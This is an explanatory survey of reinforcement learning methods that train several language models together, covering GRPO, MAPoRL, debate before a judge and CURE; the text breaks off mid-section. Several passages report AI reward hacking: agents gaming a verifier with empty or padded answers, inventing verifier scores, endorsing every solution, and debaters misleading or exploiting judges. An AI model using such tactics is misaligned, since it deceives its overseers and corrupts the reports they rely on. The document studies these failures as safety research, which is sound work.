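# Reinforcement learning for multi-agent language-model systems: existing methods and their single-interaction limits

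## How several language models are trained together

Multi-agent reinforcement learning methods train language models on the outcomes of their interactions with each other. Two or more models discuss a question, write and test code, play a game or divide up a job, and an algorithm then adjusts their weights (the numbers inside a model that determine its output) according to the result. An *agent* is a language model acting in a given role with its own context, the text it has to work from, and several agents may share the same weights. Reinforcement learning with several learners is decades old, but researchers began applying it widely to language models only in 2025.

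Developers built systems of several language models before they trained the models together. Frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT let a developer assign roles and pass messages between agents, but according to *AgentJet* (2026), they are mainly for orchestration, not learning. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, cites an analysis by Cemri and colleagues of 1,642 runs from seven frameworks, in which failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. The largest share of the failures came from how the systems were organised, not from the models inside them. This is probably partly because each model learned to answer alone, so a model that drafts solutions has never adapted to the model that checks them, as Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*.

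### Reinforcement learning on one model

Reinforcement learning treats a language model as a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each next output. The model samples its words, so the text it produces for a given prompt varies between attempts. A separate rule scores each text, so the model doesn't need to be shown a correct solution. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make text that scored above some baseline more likely and text that scored below it less likely.

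The scoring rule can be simple. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek had its model put the final answer to a maths problem in a fixed place, such as a box, where a program could compare it with the known answer. For coding problems, the program ran the model's code against test cases. Researchers call this kind of reward *verifiable*. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network as the judge on reasoning tasks, because in large training runs the model tends to find wrong outputs that the judge scores highly. Using only rule-based rewards, training raised the first version's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

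The baseline matters because the reward alone is a poor guide to how the model's weights should change. For example, a reward of 1 on a question the model always gets right is no reason to change them. An output's *advantage* is its reward minus the baseline. REINFORCE, the classic method that *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) takes as the starting point, moves the weights in the direction that would make the output more probable, scaled by the advantage. If the advantage is negative, the weights move in the opposite direction.

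Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, gets its baseline by letting the model try the same prompt several times. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation.

If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. (This divides the summed squares by $G$, as in the formula in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026). Dividing by $G-1$ would give ±0.87, with the same signs.) If only the first attempt had succeeded, its advantage would be about +1.73 and that of each failure about −0.58, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all four score the same, every advantage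 is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. DAPO, a later variant described in *MARFT* (Liao, Wen and colleagues, 2025), filters out such prompts.

In its basic form, GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt the same advantage, so the update also reinforces bad steps in a solution that ended well.

GRPO derives from proximal policy optimization (PPO), which usually takes its baseline from a second network that learns to predict the reward. GRPO drops that network, which is typically about as large as the policy and hard to train when the only reward comes at the last token.

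Both methods limit the size of each update in the same way. They divide a token's new probability by its old one, and once this ratio leaves a narrow band around 1 in the favoured direction, moving it further does not improve the objective. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced this technique, called clipping. GRPO as first published also penalises drift from a fixed reference copy of the model.

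### Several learners at once

Suppose two agents review a code change submitted by a programmer. One agent, the reader, looks for faults and comments on them. The other, the editor, answers the comments and revises the code. A test suite then runs, and both agents receive a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

The reader's reward now depends partly on the editor. Suppose the reader writes nearly the same comment in four attempts, and the editor acts on it only in the first and last. The rewards are again 1, 0, 0, 1, so GRPO makes the reader more likely to write two of the comments and less likely to write the other two, even though the difference in reward came from the editor. Working out which agent was responsible for a result is called *credit assignment*.

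The editor is learning too, so the best comments for the reader to write can change during training. Early on, the editor may handle long comments poorly, so short ones score better. A thousand updates later, it may have learned to use the detail, which changes the best length for a comment even though the reader's task is the same. Amato explains that if the other agents stayed fixed, each agent would face an ordinary single-agent problem with the others as part of its environment. Because they learn too, that environment is *nonstationary*, and a standard single-agent method such as Q-learning may never settle. Methods that adjust a policy directly, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, are guaranteed under mild assumptions to reach only a local optimum, which can be a mediocre arrangement that no small change improves.

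Even after learning has gone well, the models can fail to coordinate. If two naming conventions are equally good, either one would suit both the reader and the editor, but they fail if they choose differently.

*Co-training*, or updating several agents in the same run, is attractive because the agents can also adapt to each other. Zeng and colleagues trained a generator that answers maths and coding problems together with an evaluator that can send an answer back, with up to three generator turns on the maths problems. They capped each maths response at 5,120 tokens, which often cut off their small models' answers. The evaluator learned to catch these unfinished answers. In the version with 1.7 billion parameters and separate weights for the two roles, it accepted only 73 of 756 wrong first attempts that the cap had cut off. It rarely caught ordinary mistakes, rejecting only 2 of 99 wrong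 attempts that were complete. The generator learned to finish the returned work on a later turn. The pair reached 57.6% on the maths problems, against 49.9% for one response from a model that had trained alone.

Part of that gain comes from the team being able to write more text. At the larger model sizes, giving the single model a longer output limit closed most of the gap. The other two workflows did no better than copies of the solo-trained model placed in every role. Co-training can therefore produce a joint strategy that no agent would learn by itself, but it does not always beat filling the same roles with a model trained alone.

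The relationship between the agents' rewards determines what there is to learn. Rewards are *cooperative* when all agents receive the same one, as in the code review. They are *competitive* when one agent's gain is another's loss, as in chess. They are *mixed* when the agents' interests only partly overlap. For example, two sellers may both profit from keeping prices steady, while each would like to undercut the other. For the cooperative case, *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites experiments on the video game StarCraft in which PPO agents with shared weights, trained on the plain team reward, matched more elaborate methods. Older research had put much effort into refining the team reward, which looks like a weak signal for any one agent.

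### Shared weights and partial views

A designer can use one set of weights for all roles, called a *shared policy*, and assign each role through the prompt, or use separate weights for each role. Agents with a shared policy still have separate contexts, so the reader and the editor can have different information. In *self-play*, a model competes or cooperates with copies of itself.

Sharing one model across roles pools the training data, because the model can use what it learns as a reader when it acts as an editor, but the roles can also interfere with each other. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) compared shared and separate policies for a searcher and an answer-writer built on an 8-billion-parameter model. The shared policy was slightly ahead early in training, but the separate policies later overtook it and kept widening their lead.

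Zeng and colleagues found larger differences in a workflow where three agents answer independently and a fourth, the aggregator, picks or combines their answers. At 4 billion parameters, the workflow solved 68.2% of the maths problems with separate policies and 59.4% with a shared one. They traced the shared policy's slow learning to averaging the loss over the tokens of each output. The aggregator writes much shorter outputs than the three solvers, so this gave it a disproportionately large influence on the shared policy's updates. After the loss was reweighted, the shared policy matched the separate ones in learning speed and peak accuracy, and also tended to decline after the peak as they did. These comparisons rest on one training run per configuration, but much of the shared policy's apparent disadvantage may come from untuned loss weighting.

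A common way to give agents separate weights is to keep one frozen base model and add a small trainable component, an *adapter*, for each role. This uses fewer resources than training several complete models. Zeng and colleagues used adapters in both of their arrangements, and *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) gave one to every agent so that different roles could develop. Fully separate models become necessary when the agents come from different model families. Liao and colleagues note that the standard multi-agent version of PPO assumes shared parameters, and therefore identical sets of possible actions, an assumption that fails for models with different vocabularies.

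Training can also use information that the agents will lack at run time. For example, a second network that estimates the baseline can read both agents' contexts during training, after which the developer discards it. At run time, the reader and the editor each act only on their own context. This is *centralized training for decentralized execution*, the most common arrangement in multi-agent reinforcement learning according to Amato. The other options are to let every agent act on all agents' information at run time, or to have each agent learn separately from the start.

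The usual formal model of such a team is the *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. Its name is worse than its content. It specifies:

- the agents, and the actions open to each of them;
- the possible states of the world, and how likely each next state is, given the current one and what all the agents do;
- what each agent observes, which is usually only part of the state;
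- a single reward for the whole team;
- the number of steps before everything stops, called the *horizon*.

In the code review example, the state includes the full code base and the hidden tests. The reader sees the submitted change, the editor sees the comments, and neither sees the tests. Each agent's policy maps that agent's history of observations and actions to its next action. According to Amato, recent work on language models treats the prompt as the observation, the complete response as one action, and the turn limit as the horizon.

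The problem is very hard to solve exactly when each agent sees only part of the situation. With four agents, four actions each, five possible observations and ten steps, the number of joint policies has more than 23 million digits. Practical methods therefore search for a good policy rather than the best one.

The Dec-POMDP fits some of these systems only loosely because it assumes that agents share a reward and act simultaneously. Players in a competitive game do not share a reward, so the game needs a more general model called a partially observable stochastic game. Language-model agents mostly take turns and build on each other's output, so Liao and colleagues proposed a variant, the Flex-POMDP, that explicitly represents which agent's action depends on which.

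### Turn, interaction, episode and series

A *turn* is one message or move by one agent. An *interaction* is all the turns the agents take on one task, from the prompt to the outcome. For example, a reader and an editor might alternate comments and replies about a change for ten turns before the tests run. At turn ten, the editor can use something the reader wrote at turn three. These ten turns are one interaction, and a longer discussion would be too, because there is still one change under review and one result.

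On Tuesday the same two agents receive a different change to review, which is a second interaction. The two interactions form a *series* if the agents can see or remember Monday's review, for example because a log of it is in their contexts. Otherwise, the two reviews are unconnected, even though the same models did both.

An *episode* is the stretch of play that the training procedure scores before resetting everything. If a developer scores Monday's review and clears both contexts before starting Tuesday's change, each day is a separate episode with one interaction. If the developer instead keeps Monday's log in view on Tuesday and trains on the total reward from both days, the two interactions form one episode, and something the reader does on Monday can lead to reward on Tuesday.

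Papers use the word "episode" inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues contrast older preference training, where an episode ends after one response, with the training of agents that act over many steps, so their distinction concerns the number of turns. Zeng and colleagues use it to mean one complete run of a workflow, which is one interaction even when the generator gets three turns. They sample eight runs per problem so that GRPO has a group to compare. These runs do not form a series of interactions, because agents in one run cannot see the others.

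*Single-interaction training* means that each episode contains exactly one interaction and that only the updated weights carry over to the next. Amato's textbook algorithm for independent learners has the same kind of reset, emptying the agent's history at the start of each episode but keeping the values learned so far. If the code reviewers train this way, on Tuesday they still have the weight changes from Monday's result, but they have no record of what either of them wrote on Monday.

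## Discussion and debate: MAPoRL and later methods

In a discussion, several agents answer the same question separately, read each other's answers and revise their own. A majority vote usually decides the final answer. Du and colleagues introduced a version in 2023 that used prompting without any training. Researchers call it multi-agent debate, although the agents are all looking for the right answer rather than taking sides.

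### What discussion achieves without training

Longer discussion does not reliably improve models' answers. In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) had three copies of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, discuss maths word problems. The group was right 67.7% of the time after the first turn, 68.8% after the second and 64.0% after the third.

Debate can also fail to help models that have already trained on maths. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five copies of Qwen3-8B-Base after ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model solved problems alone. A vote over the five first answers had an average accuracy of 54.2% across four maths benchmarks. After the agents read each other's answers and revised their own, the vote's accuracy was 53.6%.

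A model by Choi and colleagues (2025), which Liu and colleagues extend, suggests why. Suppose each of five agents has a 60% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 68% of the time. Now suppose each agent instead treats the other answers as evidence and adjusts its own belief. Those answers are also right 60% of the time, so they pull the agent towards the truth on some questions and away from it on others, and on average its belief in the right answer stays at 60%. Discussion adds something only if the agents can tell good reasoning from bad. In the extended model, an agent's expected probability of being right after round $t$ is

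$$\mathbb{E}[p_t] = p_{t-1} + \frac{\delta_{t-1}}{S_{t-1} + C}$$

where $S_{t-1}$ is the weight of the evidence the agent has already taken in and $C$ is the weight that each round adds. The term $\delta$ measures how far the agent's own checking favours the right answer, beyond what its current belief would give. If the agents only count each other's answers, $\delta$ is zero. The purpose of training is to make it positive.

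### How MAPoRL trains a discussion

Park and colleagues trained agents on the discussions themselves. Each one goes as follows:

1. Every agent answers the question alone.
2. A separate model, the verifier, gives each answer a score between 0 and 1.
3. Every agent reads the question, the earlier answers and their scores, and answers again. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the last turn.
4. The training algorithm turns the scores into a reward for each answer and updates the agents' weights.

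The verifier estimates the probability that an answer is correct. To train it for maths, the researchers had a model write 100 solutions to each of 7,463 word problems from the GSM8K dataset. They used 20 correct and 20 incorrect solutions per problem, adding more where the model had produced too few of either kind. The trained verifier classified 91% of solutions correctly.

One transcript gives an example of a useful discussion. The agents are asked how many new limbs people will have after fifteen days if a serum makes them grow an extra arm every three days and an extra leg every five days. The agents first answered 2, 12 and 4, and the verifier gave all three low scores. Two of them had already worked out that there would be five arms and three legs but had combined the numbers wrongly. On the second turn, all three trained agents added the numbers and answered 8. Untrained agents that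 started from the same first answers were all wrong again, and one invented a verifier score of 0.932 for its own answer.

An answer's reward depends on its own score and on the scores of later answers, which it may have influenced. For the answer $s_{t,a}$ that agent $a$ gives at turn $t$, the reward is

$$R(s_{t,a}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V(s_{t,a}) + \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{t'-t}\, \frac{1}{A}\sum_{j=1}^{A} V(s_{t',j})}{\sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{t'-t}}\right]$$

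where $V$ is the verifier's score, $A$ is the number of agents and $T$ is the number of turns. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later turns count. The expectation is there because the other agents' replies vary between attempts.

For example, suppose two agents talk for three turns and $\gamma$ is 1. One agent's first answer scores 0.2, the two answers on the second turn average 0.7, and those on the third average 0.9. The reward for the first answer is (0.2 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.6, whereas with $\gamma$ at 0 it would be 0.2. A wrong answer can receive a good reward if it contains an idea that others use. It can also receive one by luck, because the formula credits it with every later improvement, whatever the cause.

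Park and colleagues also define a simpler reward that counts only the agent's own later answers. Their list of training settings refers to this simpler reward, so it is unclear whether the reported results used the full formula.

MAPoRL then added incentives for correcting mistakes and for persuading others. An agent earns a bonus $\alpha_1$ for switching from a wrong answer to a right one when most of the others were already right, and $\alpha_0$ when most of them were wrong. It loses the same amounts for switching from right to wrong. For persuasion, if the majority moves from wrong to right, an agent earns $\beta_1$ if its own previous answer was right, and $\beta_0$ if that answer was wrong but may still have helped. If the majority moves from right to wrong, the agent loses the corresponding amount.

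These bonuses had small effects. In two-turn discussions where the majority was right, agents corrected a wrong answer 17.6 percentage points more often than they abandoned a right one. Setting $\alpha_1$ to 2 raised this margin to 19.2 points. When the majority was wrong, changing $\alpha_0$ raised the margin only from 6.6 to 6.8 points. The results for $\beta$ are hard to interpret because the reported columns don't match their definitions.

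The learning algorithm is a multi-agent version of PPO, in which each agent has a separate adapter and baseline network for every turn. It assigns the reward to the last token of an answer and penalizes drift from the original model.

Once a learned verifier exists, training needs no known answers, but the agents found ways to exploit the verifier. They wrote answers with almost no reasoning, and when the researchers set a minimum length, the agents sometimes filled the space with meaningless text. They also repeated tokens and added stray symbols after the final answer. The researchers penalised each of these behaviours, in some cases by 10 points, when a perfect answer scores 1.

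### The argument for training agents together

Park and colleagues use a simple game to argue that training one agent alone is not enough. Two agents work on a hard question for two turns. On each turn, an agent either collaborates, by contributing a partial idea, or acts alone, by giving the best conventional answer it can. Acting alone earns a higher immediate reward. But if both agents collaborate on the first turn, they can combine their ideas, and each receives a reward of 1 on the second turn, which represents an almost certainly correct answer.

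Suppose that acting alone pays 0.5 and collaborating pays 0.3. If the agents have not combined their ideas by the second turn, each does best by acting alone. An agent's total over both turns then depends on what the two agents do first:

| | Partner collaborates first | Partner acts alone first |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent collaborates first** | 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| **Agent acts alone first** | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

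Now suppose only one agent is learning, and its partner collaborates with a fixed probability $\pi$. Write $R_{\text{col}}$ for the reward for collaborating, $R_{\text{ind}}$ for acting alone and $R_{\text{syn}}$ for the combined answer. Collaborating is the better choice if

$$(R_{\text{syn}} - R_{\text{ind}})\,\pi \ge R_{\text{ind}} - R_{\text{col}}$$

With these numbers, $\pi$ has to be at least 0.4. If the partner collaborates only 30% of the time, collaborating earns 0.95 on average and acting alone earns 1.0, so the agent learns to act alone. More training would not help, because acting alone is the best response to that partner.

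If both agents learn, they can settle on collaborating or on acting alone, and neither would gain by being the only one to switch. To predict which they reach, Park and colleagues add a small bonus for randomness to each agent's objective and let it shrink to zero. The agents then end up collaborating if $R_{\text{syn}} > 3R_{\text{ind}} - 2R_{\text{col}}$. This is the condition in the proof; the main text has the two rewards the wrong way round. In the example the right-hand side is 0.9, so they collaborate. If acting alone paid 0.6, the right-hand side would be 1.2. Both agents would then act alone and earn 1.2 each, although collaborating would have given them 1.3. Co-training therefore doesn't guarantee collaboration, which is the reason for the added incentives.

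The researchers also solved versions with 10 and 20 turns and randomly drawn rewards. An agent with a fixed partner tended to avoid collaborating, even when the partner collaborated 70% of the time. Two agents that adapted to each other collaborated much more often from the first turn.

This argument is less convincing for language models than for the game. The fixed partner in the game ignores what the agent does, whereas even an untrained language model reads the other agent's answer and may change its own. The experiments with language models don't settle this, because none compares co-training with reinforcement learning on a single agent. Park and colleagues call the discussion a repeated game, but every turn concerns the same question, so this report counts it as one interaction. An agent gets no information about how its partner behaved on earlier questions.

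### What the trained agents learned

Most of the experiments used Phi-3-mini, with two agents in training and three in testing. Training ran over three turns and used 12,800 problems from either TinyGSM, a synthetic extension of GSM8K, or ANLI, a dataset of deliberately difficult questions about whether one statement follows from another. The researchers left the first turn untrained so that any gain had to come from the discussion. On both datasets, the trained agents improved from turn to turn, while the untrained ones did not, even with twice the output length. The paper shows these main results only as a plot.

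MAPoRL reports figures for transfer to unseen tasks. Agents trained only on ANLI improved from 67.7% to 72.0% over three turns on GSM8K, while untrained agents fell to 64.0%. Agents trained on maths improved from 48.2% to 50.7% on ANLI, while untrained agents fell to 46.8%.

The gains do not seem to come from the models getting better at maths. When the trained models for the second and third turns answered GSM8K questions alone, they scored 60.4% and 61.1%, against 60.9% for the original model. They may have learned partly to follow the verifier's scores, which they could see during the discussion and which were right more often than the agents.

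Imitating good discussions did not work as well. The researchers generated 12,800 discussions with untrained agents and trained a model to reproduce the best 1,280. Its accuracy was 57.8% on the second turn, about 11 points below the untrained model, and fell to 52.5% on the third. The researchers also trained Phi-3-mini with a partner from another model family, either Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3-8B, and the trained pairs did better than untrained pairs.

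### Self-Debate RL and MADA-RL

Training several agents through whole discussions takes a lot of compute. Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning (Liu and colleagues) instead trains a single model on its own conflicting answers. The model first writes eight answers to a maths problem. The algorithm then puts two of them into a new prompt and has the model answer again, four or eight times. Every answer from either round gets a reward of +1 if it matches the known answer and −1 if it doesn't, and all of them update the same weights.

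The best version pairs an example of the most common answer with one of the second most common, in shuffled order. The most common answer is often right, so if it always came first, a model could learn to pick the first answer without checking either.

With Qwen3-8B-Base, five agents trained this way reached 61.6% accuracy after one round of discussion, compared with 53.6% after ordinary training. Discussion raised accuracy by 4.9 points over the initial vote, whereas after ordinary training it lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. A single model answering alone also improved, from 52.7% to 56.3%. Some of the improvement may come from the extra answers in training. The gain from discussion was smaller for weaker models such as Qwen2.5-3B, whose accuracy after discussion rose from 33.6% to 35.8%.

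Training on known answers prevents the model from learning to agree on a mistake, because a wrong answer earns −1 even if most agents give it. It gives no protection at run time, when the answer is unknown. On three of the four benchmarks, accuracy rose in the early rounds of discussion and then declined. The formula for $p_t$ explains the shrinking gains, since new evidence matters less as $S$ grows. The decline probably comes from the agents' answers becoming more alike, which makes voting less useful. Liu and colleagues show that $N$ agents whose answers have correlation $\rho$ are equivalent to about $N / (1 + (N-1)\rho)$ independent agents. With a correlation of 0.5, five agents are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

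In *MADA-RL*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) also used known answers but trained separate agents for two roles. Generators answer first, and critics read their answers and write new ones. Three generators train alone, each on its own 7,500 maths problems. Their answers then become fixed training material for three critics. Because the two roles never learn at the same time, the critics don't have to adapt to changing generators, but the generators can't learn to write answers that are useful to a critic.

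A critic's advantage depends on how well the generators did:

$$A_C = 2\,(c - g) + \ell$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the critic's answer is correct and 0 otherwise, $g$ is the share of generators that were correct, and $\ell$ is a small term, between −0.5 and 0.5, that favours short answers. Ignoring $\ell$, if one of three generators was correct, a correct critic gets +1.33 and a wrong critic gets −0.67. If all three were correct, a correct critic gets 0 and a wrong critic gets −2.

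Subtracting $g$ from the reward is meant to reward critics for correcting mistakes instead of repeating right answers. In theory this should make little difference, because $g$ doesn't depend on what the critic writes, so subtracting it changes how noisy the updates are but not their average direction. The experiments are consistent with this. Critics with the standard GRPO advantage reached 41.1%, against 41.9% for the new one, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.095).

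In the main result, training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score across five maths benchmarks from 39.9% to 41.9%, using three generators and three critics both before and after training. The untrained model scored 36.1% alone, so this arrangement improved the score more than training did. It produces about 34,000 tokens per question, and Pulici and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared it with voting that used the same number of tokens.

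### CoMAS and Co-RL

Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, did without known answers. One agent proposes a solution, another looks for faults in it, and a third scores the solution from 1 to 3 in light of the criticism. A random draw decides which agent takes each role. The solver's reward is

$$r_{\text{solver}} = \frac{\text{score} - 1}{2}$$

and the critic's reward is 1 minus that. If the solution holds up, the solver gets 1 and the critic gets 0, and a fatal mistake reverses this. The scoring agent gets 0, or −1 if its output has the wrong format, so it gains nothing directly by favouring either side.

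These opposed rewards keep the agents from approving everything. In one test, the researchers removed the scoring step, let the critics' verdicts set the solver's reward, and rewarded critics for agreeing with each other. The agents learned to endorse every solution, and rewards rose towards the maximum. In another test, they removed the critics, and the scoring became steadily harsher. Both versions performed worse than the untrained model.

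The full method gave modest gains with four copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. A trained agent working alone improved from 84.0% to 85.4% on GSM8K and from 68.9% to 70.7% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. In discussion, the HumanEval score rose from 71.3% to 77.4%, but scores on most other benchmarks rose by less than 2 points. The largest gain was on GSM8K in a conversation set up with AutoGen, from 52.6% to 72.4%. Since the untrained model already scored 84.0% alone, the training mostly recovered accuracy that the model had lost in the conversation. Opposed rewards also can't correct a mistake that all the agents share, because the scoring agent would miss it too.

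*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) removed the discussion as well, so the models never read each other's text. Two models with separate weights each answer a question 12 times. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the other model's most common answer and 0 otherwise.

In the theory behind this method, training with a peer can help or harm a model. Suppose two models have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ of answering a given question correctly, and treat all wrong answers as one for simplicity. If a model trains on its own majority answer, that answer becomes more likely, so the model ends up right if its probability started above 0.5 and wrong if it started below. If the two models train on each other's answers, both end up right when $p_A + p_B > 1$ and wrong when the sum is below 1. For example, if the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, the weaker model ends up right, though it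 would have ended up wrong by itself. If they are 0.6 and 0.3, both end up wrong, though the stronger model would have ended up right by itself.

The method therefore needs models that make different mistakes. Before training, exactly one model in a pair was right on 29–31% of problems when the two came from different families, compared with 19–25% when they were copies of the same model. The best version of Co-RL pairs models from different families and gives one of them reworded questions. Across twelve runs, Yang and colleagues found that pairs that disagreed more at the end of training had larger gains over models trained on their own votes (r = 0.88).

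That version raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks by 3.0 to 7.9 points, depending on the model. Qwen2.5-7B went from 50.4% to 58.3%, slightly more than the 57.9% it reached by training on known answers. Using two models doubles the computation, so the researchers also trained each model in a pair separately on its own votes and allowed the same number of attempts at test time. The Co-RL pairs still scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher.

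In the setting Xue and colleagues used, Co-RL averaged 63.0% and CoMAS 58.9%, according to CoMAS's published figures. The partner from another model family may explain part of this difference. Still, models seem able to learn from their peers without exchanging messages, at least on questions where a program can compare the final answers.

### Debate before a judge

A judge's verdict can also supply the reward when nobody knows the answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people overseeing them. Two copies of a model defend different answers to a question, and the judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which copy wins. The judge might never find a subtle mistake alone but could recognise it once the other copy points it out.

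*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first study to show that training debaters could make a judge more accurate. Two debaters based on Llama3-8B read a short story and argued about a multiple-choice question on it, one defending the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts, and it could read only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Each debater made an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both.

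The debaters first learned to imitate existing debates and then practised against themselves. On each turn, the learning debater wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. A form of direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons between pairs of outputs, then made the debater more likely to write the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side.

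Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points on 433 test questions, although their reward did not depend on which answer was correct. For comparison, Arnesen and colleagues trained "consultants", which argue for an assigned answer with no opponent. The consultants became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. After training, the consultants also quoted 70% fewer words from the story, while the debaters quoted 96% more.

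The benefit of debate probably came from the judge seeing evidence for both sides, not from rebuttals. Averaged over different stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant and 77% with a debate. It was right 75% of the time when it read speeches from two consultants who had not seen each other's. Debates with only opening speeches were as useful as full ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found something similar for untrained debaters on code and logic problems, where removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single critique gave most of the benefit, but only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critique.

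A debater can win while defending a wrong answer because the reward depends on the judge's confidence, not on whether the answer is correct. In the experiment with short stories, one debater always had to defend a wrong answer, and it earned the same reward for persuading the judge as its opponent did. If a judge is right 77% of the time, the wrong answer wins the other 23% of debates, and training on those verdicts makes the speeches that misled the judge more likely.

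The two goals coincide only if true answers are easier to defend. They may not be when the judge can't check an important claim, or when a debater makes an argument so long and complicated that nobody can find the flaw, which Barnes (2020) called the obfuscated arguments problem. Each debate is also separate, so a debater that misled the judge in one isn't penalized for it in the next.

An opponent seems to make a judge harder to exploit. Arnesen and colleagues tested their models on GPT-4o, a judge not used in training. The debaters that did best with the original judge also did best with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. This suggests that the consultants had partly learned what worked on the original judge.

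More recent experiments with reinforcement learning have had mixed results. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on maths problems with a weaker model as the judge. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which the critic exploited the judge by raising spurious objections. In that paper's own experiments, debate kept the judge reliable throughout training, raised the answering model's peak accuracy, and prevented the decline that otherwise followed.

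## A coder and a tester that improve each other: CURE and Code-A1

A computer can check a program by running it, whereas the judge of a debate has to work out which side is right. In programming contests, a *unit test* is an input and the output a correct program should give. One agent, the coder, can write programs while another, the tester, writes unit tests. Running the programs on the tests gives information about both. A correct program passes every correct test, so any failure means the program or the test is wrong.

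When code fails a generated test, the failure alone doesn't show whether the code or the test is wrong. Training therefore also needs either tests or a solution already known to be correct.

Writing a test is often easier than solving the problem, because the tester can pick a small input and work out the answer by hand, without a method that works for every input. For example, one problem asks for a program that cuts a list of numbers into three consecutive parts so that the first numbers of the parts have the smallest possible sum. A model trained in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) chose the list 2, 3, 4, 1, compared all three ways of cutting it and correctly gave the answer 6.

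### One training step in CURE

Wang, Yang and colleagues call their method CURE. It uses a shared policy for the coder and the tester. In the main experiments, a training step does the following for each problem:

1. The model reads the problem and writes 16 programs.
2. Under a different prompt, the model reads the same problem and writes 16 unit tests. It doesn't see the programs.
3. A computer runs every program on every generated test, and also on the problem's *ground-truth tests*, the trusted tests that come with the training data.
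4. The results fill a table with a row for each program and a column for each test. An entry is 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails.
5. The training algorithm uses the table to compute a reward for each program and each generated test. It then updates the weights with GRPO, first on the programs and then on the tests.

The coder and the tester never exchange messages. Each problem is one interaction, in which each agent takes a single turn without seeing the other's.

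The reward for program $s_j$ is the number of ground-truth tests it passes. If there are $t$ of them, and $G_{ji}$ is 1 when the program passes ground-truth test $i$ and 0 otherwise,

$$R(s_j) = \sum_{i=1}^{t} G_{ji}$$

The reward for tests is based on how the model uses them after training. The model writes several programs and several tests, then submits the program that passes the most tests. This works only if correct programs pass more tests than wrong ones.

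Suppose a generated test is correct with probability $p_u$. A correct program always passes a correct test and, in this simplified model, always fails a wrong one. A wrong program passes a correct test with probability $p_{01}$ and a wrong test with probability $p_{00}$. Now compare a correct program with a wrong one on a single test. The correct program gains a point on its rival if the test is correct and the rival fails it. It loses a point if the test is wrong and the rival happens to pass it. In every other case the two get the same result, so the expected gain per test is

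$$\mu = p_u(1 - p_{01}) - (1 - p_u)\,p_{00}$$

If $\mu$ is positive, a correct program is almost certain to pass more tests than a wrong one, given enough tests. With $m$ tests, the probability is at least about $1 - e^{-\mu^2 m/8}$. For example, if 80% of the tests are correct, and wrong programs pass 40% of the correct tests and 10% of the wrong ones, $\mu$ is 0.48 − 0.02 = 0.46. With 16 tests, the actual probability is more than 99.9%, although the general bound guarantees only about 34%.

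A useful tester therefore writes tests that correct programs pass and wrong programs fail. $\mu$ is zero if every program passes the tests or if every program fails them.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, which is doubtful when one model writes all of them. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-Based Test Generation* that agents with the same model and context can make correlated errors. If the model misreads a problem in the same way when it writes the code and the tests, the tests will accept incorrect code.

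CURE estimates $\mu$ for each generated test from that test's column in the table. Let $B_{lk}$ be the result of program $l$ on generated test $k$, and let $I_l$ be 1 if program $l$ passes all the ground-truth tests and 0 otherwise. After dropping a factor that is the same for every test, the reward is

$$R(u_k) = -\sum_{l}(1 - I_l)\,B_{lk} + \Big(\prod_{l:\,I_l = 1} B_{lk}\Big)\sum_{l}(1 - I_l)$$

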